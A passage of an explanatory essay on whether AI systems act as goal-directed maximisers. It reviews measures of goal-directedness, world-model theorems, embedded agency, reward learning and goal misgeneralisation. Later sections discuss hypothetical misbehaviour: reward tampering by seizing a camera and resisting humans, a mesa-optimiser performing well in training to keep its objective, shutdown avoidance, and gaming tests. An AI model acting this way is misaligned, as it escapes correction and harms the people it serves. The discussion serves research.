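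A company board can have cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards under strong commercial pressure still decide by majority vote, presumably because voting has other advantages and they rarely meet a dealer offering the three trades that would exploit such a cycle.

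It also isn't obvious that an incoherent system would want to become coherent. Suppose it prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and it is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If it prefers $A$ to $C$, it will spend resources to get $A$ instead of $C$, which its designer considers a worse outcome. This is a problem for the first of Grace's three routes, in which the agent corrects itself. Developers and competitors could still push the system towards coherence, since they don't share its circular preferences.

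Bales argues against the third claim using Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. To predict how advanced systems will behave, we therefore have to add assumptions about which utility functions they are likely to have.

### The version that survives

A weaker argument survives Bales's and Grace's criticisms. A system that already cares about outcomes such as money, stamps or finished work, and sometimes wastes them through inconsistent choices, will be under pressure to become more consistent. The pressure will be greatest in situations that the system meets often and in which it wastes a lot. Over time the system should come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser in those situations, though it may keep gaps and inconsistencies elsewhere.

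This argument assumes that the system has preferences about the world, and that the system, its developers or its rivals can detect the waste and correct it using fewer resources than it wastes. The system needn't care only about results. For example, a coding assistant can be fully coherent even if it would never open a forbidden folder, whatever it could gain.

One commenter on Shah's post thinks that training supplies the missing preferences. If developers grade a system on what it eventually achieves, they will give low grades to strategies that go in circles, much as natural selection worked against such strategies in animals. Shah's construction doesn't refute this, because a system that liked circular trades would get low grades. But the commenter's claim is about what a particular kind of training produces, so we can't settle it with theorems about rational choice.

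## How can one tell a maximiser from a system that can merely be described as one?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some objective. Shah's twitching robot and a wall thermostat both fit that description, but nobody expects either to seize resources. We therefore need a way to tell systems whose objective explains what they do from systems whose objective only redescribes it. Behavioural accounts base the distinction on what a system does, or would do in other circumstances, while structural accounts base it on internal features such as a stored objective or a search through plans.

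### Explaining by goals and explaining by mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known behavioural account. The "intentional stance" treats something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. The "physical stance" predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical makeup. In Dennett's view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and its internal workings are secondary. A falling stone fails this test because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, whereas a desire to reach the ground does not.

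Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, then weighs two kinds of explanation. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

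$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Here $M_d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that device rules assign to the observed outputs, averaged over all the rules the observer considers. $M_g(y \mid x)$ is the corresponding average over goals, and allows for agents that sometimes choose badly.

One experiment tested this method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible device rules chose each move based on the previous move and whatever was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". When it ran in circles, they were more than 100 million to 1 in favour of "device". A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, still counted as an agent because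 that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device explanation fits this path much better if agents must keep one goal throughout, but the agent explanation fits much better if they may occasionally switch. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective.

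Shah thinks that if we use this kind of account to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to harmless systems. Many people without technical training find it easiest to explain their laptop by supposing that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. "Our best model of this system is that it has a goal" may reflect only how little we know. His opponent in that exchange replied that a mouse also has goals and isn't dangerous, and that danger grows with the power of the optimiser in our best model.

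Attributing a goal to the mouse also helps us predict its behaviour, while attributing one to the laptop doesn't. If we believe that a mouse wants cheese, we can predict which way it will turn in a maze it has never seen. Believing that a laptop wants to annoy us lets us explain every crash afterwards, but not predict when the next one will come. Shah's objection therefore defeats arguments that start from our ignorance of how a system works, but not those that start from successful predictions in new situations.

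### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop water, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake the rock for an agent.

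In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

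Choosing left gives 0.3. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left also becomes better if $q$ stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25, since the mouse then usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that pursues cheese will switch to the left in both cases, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, while a mouse with a habit of turning right will keep turning right.

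This test requires experiments in which the system can find out about the change. A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved will go the wrong way even if cheese is all it cares about.

### How much does a goal help us predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness by degree. They ask how well somebody could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ with some level of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is

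$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At zero every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. Among all policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. With $k$ available actions, the score compares the best such prediction with a blind guess:

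$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\Big]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For a mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The prediction's average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, against $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin flip, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. So does one that always runs away, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets the cheese, the score is zero.

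Success at a hard task is better evidence of a goal than success at an easy one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a target while a wind pushed it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score for goal-directedness fell, because more policies would have done well.

The score also depends on which variables $U$ may refer to. If $U$ may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the twitching robot counts as a utility maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining $U$ over things outside the system, such as where the cheese ends up. But if an observer leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low, so they don't treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goal.

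They also prove that the measure can't always separate ends from means. If everything a system does today affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must score at least as high on goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. This helps with detecting long-term goals early, but it also means that a device seeking printing presses in order to make stamps could look exactly like one whose final goal is the presses.

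*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this measure and attempts to find goals inside a system, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The observer does have to choose the variables, but after that, it is a fact about the mouse and its surroundings that cheese predicts its movements better than chance.

### The thermostat and the chess program

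The four accounts differ on the thermostat, which switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. They differ less on a chess program that searches through possible moves.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | A borderline agent: "it wants the room near 20 degrees" predicts about as well as the switching rule | An agent: "it wants to win" predicts that it will punish blunders in positions nobody has seen before |
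| Orseau and colleagues | Close to 50%, because the two descriptions are about equally simple | Close to 100%, because the goal is far simpler to state than the mechanism |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent by itself | An agent if it can take new rules into account |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 per decision when the right choice is clear, the maximum for two actions | At most 3.4 per move, if there are 30 legal moves |

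Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" between agent and device. Details of its behaviour can favour treating it as a device. A goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees doesn't by itself explain why the heating waits until 19 to come on. In the earlier example of the candle near the sensor, the heating does what the switching rule predicts, not what a goal about the room would predict.

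Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch it on below 19 degrees and make the room colder, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it to switch on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which don't change after training ends but would have come out differently in a different training environment. In such cases, much of the system's apparent purpose belongs to the process that made it.

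We can apply the test to chess by changing the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. If the program looks up the rules each time it searches, editing them will change its moves. A network that had learned to pick good moves without searching would keep trying to checkmate its opponent until somebody retrained it. It is debatable whether editing the rules informs the program of a change, as moving the cheese informs the mouse, or turns it into a different program. The distinction is also unclear for language models, since we can describe a change to one in words without altering the network.

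The thermostat gets a high MEG score because, whenever the room is clearly too cold or too warm, it takes the action that brings the temperature closer to 20, just as the perfect mouse always runs to the cheese. The chess program can score higher mainly because a choice among 30 moves can give more evidence of a purpose than a choice between two. Its score will be below the maximum when several moves are equally good. MEG measures how much evidence there is that a system pursues a goal, but not whether anything inside the system resembles planning.

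Orseau and colleagues illustrate the same limitation with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. One of its networks chooses a move directly from the position and plays at a high level even without the program's usual search. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is short. The network therefore counts as an agent just as strongly as a program that works through thousands of variations.

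### Looking inside

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in well but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it is. The thermostat doesn't search either. The chess program qualifies, because it compares lines of play and contains an explicit rule for scoring them. To classify AlphaGo's move-picking network, we would have to find out what its weights compute.

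Ngo prefers these "cognitive" definitions to behavioural ones. He points out that the intentional stance works only if we already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have. We know that about people and familiar machines, but not about a network with a trillion parameters. He also argues that when a system pursues its goals imperfectly, we have to study its thinking to find out what they are. For example, a chess player who keeps protecting the queen and losing the game may care more about the queen than about winning, or may want to win but overrate the queen. Orseau's and MacDermott's methods allow for mistakes but model them as random noise, so a consistent mistake, such as overrating the queen, can look like a different goal.

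But Ngo isn't satisfied with Hubinger's definition either. He asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also thinks the definition fails to distinguish planners such as humans from gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which only ever makes small local improvements. He proposes six properties that a system can have to different degrees:

- awareness of itself as part of the world
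- planning
- choosing plans by their consequences
- sensitivity to effects that are large or far off
- coherence
- flexibility when circumstances change

A thermostat has almost none of the six properties on Ngo's list. A chess program plans and chooses by consequences, but it has no model of itself and considers nothing beyond the board, so however well it plans, it has no reason to seize power plants. Ngo's list is less precise than the other definitions, but it includes properties that the argument for danger relies on.

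### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

If systems that behave like agents nearly always contain a world model, an objective and a search, the choice between behavioural and structural accounts matters little in practice. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* traces the question to Scott Garrabrant and John Wentworth. The obvious counterexample is an enormous table that lists a strong move for every chess position, which would play like a chess program without searching.

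Garrabrant doesn't think such a table refutes the idea, because somebody would have had to fill it in. There are more than $10^{40}$ chess positions, and the only practical way to find a good move for each might be to run a search. His version of the claim is therefore that wherever we see agent-like behaviour, there is agent-like structure in the system itself, in its history, or in whatever brought it to our attention. This is plausible, but much weaker than saying the structure must be in the system itself. If the search happened only while somebody was making the table, the finished table won't come up with new plans when circumstances change.

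Dovetail argues informally that some of the structure is in the system itself. An action that helps in one environment may do harm in another, so a system that succeeds in many environments has to use its inputs to work out which one it is in. To do that, it needs some kind of model. Nobody has turned this argument into a general proof that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* says it is not precise enough to count even as a conjecture.

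### What a capable agent must know

There is a theorem about one of the parts, the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ in its environment, with

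$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We tell the agent to press it ten times and give it two ways to succeed. It can step left first, in which case the door must open at most $k$ times, or step right first, in which case the door must open more than $k$ times. Its first step shows which result its policy treats as more likely. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent will step right when $k$ is 2 and left when $k$ is 3. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3.

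If a transition has probability 0.5, we can estimate that probability to within 0.07 from the policy of an optimal agent that handles goals of depth 101. If the agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, the error bound is 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore know a lot about its environment if it can pursue very long sequences of subgoals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for goals about only the next step needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

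The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must also see the full state and act without randomness. Richens and colleagues tested a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's success condition, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment as long as the agent did well on average.

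*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by covering agents that act randomly and agents that see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by flipping a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Oddly, even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must know the transition probabilities to pick the right bet, and it may then achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick, because his proof lets them wander at random for any length of time.

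These theorems show that the information is in the policy but, as Richens and colleagues stress, they don't show that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that met the success condition would contain the same information. The theorems also cover only agents that can pursue many different goals, so they don't apply to a thermostat or an ordinary chess program. And they don't imply that the agent has an objective of its own, because somebody else supplies the goals.

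The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable and still be badly wrong about unusual possibilities, which Hay's device needed to model accurately.

The theorems still go beyond the coherence argument. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's beliefs and utility function from consistent preferences, but both can be derived even for a system that has learned nothing true about its environment. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities by assuming that the agent is competent, without assuming that its preferences are consistent.

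### Where does the agent stop?

All these accounts, including the structural ones, assume that we know where the system ends and its environment begins. Abram Demski and Garrabrant question this in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They describe Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. AIXI is in the same position. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same materials as that world, is much smaller than it, and can alter herself.

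The formula for expected utility depends on $P(s \mid h, a)$, the probability of an outcome given an action. Suppose Emmy knows herself so well that she is certain which action she will take. Every other action then has probability zero, and calculating the probability of an outcome given one of those actions means dividing zero by zero, under the usual definition of conditional probability. She therefore can't compare her options.

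Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go wrong with a program that can take either \$5 or \$10. The program has access to its own code and searches for a proof that taking the \$5 yields \$5 and taking the \$10 yields nothing. If it finds one, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. If it takes the \$5, then "the program takes the \$10" is false, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything, including that the \$10 would have been worthless. So finding the proof would make its conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5.

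People reliably take the \$10, so the example exposes a gap in the theory of rational choice and doesn't predict that real machines will make this mistake. The boundary between agent and environment is a more practical problem. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, Emmy could reasonably think she controls one of them or both. A coding assistant may keep its memory in a file on the disk it is editing. The file is part of the agent when the assistant reads its notes, and part of the environment when the assistant changes or deletes them.

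The parts inside the agent may not be separate either. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the parts of the brain that make predictions are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback. People therefore predict and plan without having a world model in one part of the brain and a search process in another. Dovetail allows for this by treating its model of an agent as an ideal that real systems approach to different degrees.

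### Which claims about risk depend on the answer

Much of the case for concern doesn't depend on telling the two apart. If a system orders stamps with stolen card numbers, thousands of people lose money whether it searched for the plan, learned it as a habit or looked it up in a table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also holds for any algorithm that pushes the objective as high as the limits allow. Reliable behaviour in varied circumstances is enough to cause harms like these.

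Predictions about untested situations are more vulnerable. Suppose two assistants have only ever sent polite emails asking for spare stamps. One does it out of habit, and the other because it searches for the action that brings in the most stamps. A score based on their past behaviour could be the same for both. If both then gain access to a list of stolen card numbers, the first will keep sending emails and the second will start using the cards to order stamps. The warning that a well-behaved system may turn dangerous when it gets new options therefore requires evidence that the system is like the second assistant. That evidence could come from inside the system, or from experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues that change what its actions achieve.

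The boundary problem weakens arguments that treat a theorem about AIXI as a forecast. A physical system can't consider every computable environment, and no theory yet defines exactly what optimal choice would mean for such a system. But being part of the world also lets a machine do things AIXI can't. A machine that models itself as a physical object can work out that somebody could unplug its power cable. AIXI can't represent the computer it runs on, so it can't work out how to protect that computer.

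## Does training produce systems that maximise an objective?

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. They run a procedure that adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a network, called parameters, until the network scores well on some measure. The procedure has an objective, but the finished network need not have the same one, or any objective at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of networks that classify images. Training optimises such a network to make few mistakes, but the network doesn't generally optimise anything itself when it labels a photograph.

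Arguments like the one about the stamp collector concern what the finished system pursues, so they depend on what training puts inside it.

### What a reward does to a network

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a robot to pick up litter. The network receives a camera image $s$ and gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. The robot acts, and the developer's software issues a reward $R$. In the simplest algorithm, called REINFORCE, the parameters then change as follows:

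$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last term gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the reward multiplies it. A large reward makes the robot much more likely to repeat the action in similar situations, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

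Suppose the robot has a single parameter $z$ and picks up a piece of litter with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=0$, this probability is 50%. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the robot picks up the litter for a reward of 1, $z$ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second success raises the probability to 71%.

The reward appears here only as a multiplier during training. The robot doesn't receive it as an input or predict it when choosing an action. If the developer turns off the reward software after training, the robot will keep picking up litter. More complex algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, compare the reward with a running estimate of how well the system would do, but they still use it to adjust the parameters.

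### Turner's case against reward-seeking

Alex Turner, who was lead author on the theorems about optimal policies and power, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often misunderstand this procedure by assuming that a capable system trained on reward will come to want reward. He calls a system a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, the litter robot would be a reward optimiser if it reliably left the litter on the floor and pressed its own reward button instead.

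Turner thinks that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. When a robot trained to collect litter picks up a can, its network is presumably working out where the can is and how to move its arm, so the update makes that processing more likely to recur. If nothing in the network was concerned with reward, the update can't strengthen such a concern. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a button triggers updates. It doesn't want reward, so it wouldn't press the button to get it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because the updates could make it care about buttons instead of litter.

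Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not favour systems that seek reward in particular, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, then seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things all earn the same reward. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that try to maximise that spread.

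Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs require the learner to explore thoroughly. Turner points out that if such a guarantee applied to people, the existence of a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world could force anyone into addiction. In practice, people who never try the drug don't receive the reinforcement.

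He limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, in which the system doesn't plan by predicting its reward. He also expects capable systems to have some secondary interest in reward, as people do in pleasure. The question post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms. AIXI is a clear case because it chooses each action by ranking its options by expected reward.

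Turner's answer about selection is also weaker when training sometimes rewards a system for something other than doing the task. Suppose a coding assistant earns a reward when its tests pass, and in 5% of the training tasks it can get them to pass without fixing the bug. On those tasks, an assistant that pursues passing tests will earn more reward than one that pursues working code, so training favours it. But passing tests is still a different goal from raising the reward number. Turner has since stressed this difference in response to models that hard-code the answers to tests. He has also become less confident that training won't produce reward-seeking. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a system into a reward optimiser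 unless someone aims for that result.

### The magic box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a much more worrying conclusion about very advanced systems that learn their goal from what they observe. Its central example assumes that the designers have already chosen a good objective. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

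The agent has to work out what determines its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- The reward equals the number on the box.
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about its reward: it equals the number shown on a box, or it equals the number seen by the camera pointed at the box. An agent that pursued the number on the box would try to improve the world. To test the hypotheses, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the second predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the first hypothesis, the one its designers wanted it to believe. No experiment could have ruled out the second, because the reward really does come through the camera.

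From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. People might take the paper away, so it has a reason to stop them. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers argue that more energy can always further reduce the risk that people or asteroids will damage the camera. The agent would therefore compete with humanity for all usable energy. Similarly, in Armstrong's example of the collector who wanted exactly 15 stamps, tiny gains in certainty could justify extreme plans.

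Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the agent's beliefs and how far ahead it looks. Suppose it currently receives a reward of 0.8 per step, the experiment would reduce its total reward by 0.1, and controlling the camera would add 0.2 at each of $N$ later steps. If it gives the camera hypothesis probability $q$, it expects to gain by experimenting when $0.2\,qN > 0.1$, or $q > 1/(2N)$. That threshold is one in 2,000 with 1,000 steps left and one in ten with five steps left.

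Michael Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in the podcast interview Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system trained for one narrow task may do it well without asking what it is trying to achieve |
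| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't, though he expects ordinary progress to produce ones that do |
| It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any hypothesis about the computer that scores the game |
| Experiments cost little | An agent that cares about only the next few rewards can't spare the time |
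| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | The agent's actions may have no effect outside a closed environment |
| A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Cohen finds this fairly clear, but it matters only if the agent is much more capable than the people opposing it |

Turner challenges the idea that the agent is trying to get reward. Cohen replies that we should stop using the word "reward" and look at what a general agent has to do. If it plays a series of unfamiliar video games, it must learn what counts as success in each one from something it observes, such as the score. Some physical process produces that observation, so the agent could interfere with the process. An assistant that treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success could similarly try to control what its microphone picks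 up.

This reply is convincing for an agent that discovers its goal while acting, but the litter robot doesn't do that. Its parameters are fixed after training and it has no reward input to interpret. Language agents are in between. Their parameters usually stay the same while they work, but they read test results and user comments and change course in response. They could treat this feedback as evidence of what the user wants, or they could aim to get good feedback for its own sake.

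Cohen considers evolution a poor guide to what training will do, because evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only when real animals try it. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved to make full use of them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test policies in imagined situations and remove the ones that miss such opportunities.

He also thinks the dispute is partly about wording. He might say that a program believes reward comes from winning at chess, while Turner's side would say that it wants to win. Under either description, the program avoids the camera problem because its training or design strongly favoured one interpretation of success. The third assumption is therefore the most important point of disagreement about real systems, and the fact that developers used reinforcement learning doesn't settle it.

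### How training could build an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues describe a different way for a gap to open between the training objective and the system's own. The network needn't want reward or receive it as an input, but it must run a search of its own. Here is how this could happen:

1. A training algorithm searches through settings of the parameters for ones that score well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimiser*.
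2. Under some of those settings, the network is itself an optimiser, with its own internal standard for ranking plans or outputs. Such a network is a *mesa-optimiser*.
3. If the tasks are varied, a compact search may do better than a collection of stored responses, so the training algorithm may settle on it.
4. The training algorithm never inspects the internal standard. It adjusts the parameters only according to how well the network performs.
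5. Two standards that lead to the same performance in training are therefore equally good as far as the algorithm is concerned, even if they would lead to different actions elsewhere.

Suppose a company trains a network to plan van routes and scores it on travel time, but all the training data come from quiet roads where the shortest route is also the quickest. A network that searches for the shortest route will score as well as one that searches for the quickest. In a busy city, the network may still find the shortest route, even when traffic jams make it slower than a longer one.

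Hubinger and colleagues separate the question of when training will produce optimisers at all from the problem of inner alignment, which is what objective a learned optimiser (a "mesa-optimiser") will have and how to make it match the intended one. They also describe a more troubling possibility, that a mesa-optimiser could understand that it is in training and perform well so that training won't change its objective. More of the usual testing wouldn't reveal that its objective differs from the intended one, because the system would have a reason to pass.

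### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of a trained system that kept its skills in a new environment but seemed to pursue the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin, which is the only source of reward. The coin was always at the far right during training, but in the test it could be anywhere the character could reach.

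The trained agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. During training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared the agent with a program that chose at random among three rightward moves.

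| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing both of two possible goals | 65.42% |
| Agent told by a person which goal was right | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the random one, possibly because it avoided monsters and holes. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. The last two agents relied on a proprietary method, which took the new levels as input and generated two reward functions that fitted the training data. Armstrong and colleagues call the problem solved, although their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels and they tested the method on only one game.

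More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These remedies work when the designer knows which two things to separate. That is easy in CoinRun, but the designer of a general assistant can't list everything that happened to accompany success in training.

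A second experiment used a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it couldn't use the extras. It had learned to pursue the means, collecting keys, even though the reward covered only the end, opening chests. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the designers had rewarded the means by mistake.

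These experiments are better evidence that training can teach the wrong lesson than that it produces maximisers. "Run right and jump over things" could be a habit rather than an objective. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau's comparison of agents and devices, but they calculated that comparison only in a simple grid world. They also found that in CoinRun, the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies, which is hard to reconcile with a single stored objective guiding the whole system.

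Cohen expects such mistakes to limit how capable an agent can become. A good learner that finds the coin on the left should try one explanation of its past rewards and switch to another if the first fails. But the agents in the original test could not do this because their training had ended.

### When training leaves the goal open

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, researchers at DeepMind, used this kind of ambiguity to extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. Turner and colleagues had counted all possible reward functions, including many that no training process would produce. Krakovna and Kramár count only the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They assume the agent learns a goal from this set and then faces a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying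 assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

A simplified example shows why training may not help. Suppose training fixes the scores of 50 outcomes. The agent then meets a situation in which it can shut down or bring about any of 99 other outcomes, and training covered none of these 100. The 50 fixed scores put no limits on the new ones. If we draw the new scores independently from one distribution, staying on is best with probability 99%, the same as for an agent with no training.

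The extension accounts for training, which the original theorems were criticised for ignoring, but a weaker form of Thorstad's objection still applies. A learned goal may be far from random even where training data don't determine it. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour over shape. They also report that the failures in their experiments were consistent across training runs with different random starting points. If networks systematically tend to learn some of the goals that fit their training rather than others, we need to know what those tendencies imply about shutdown, and we can't learn that by counting the compatible goals.

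### From predicting text to completing tasks

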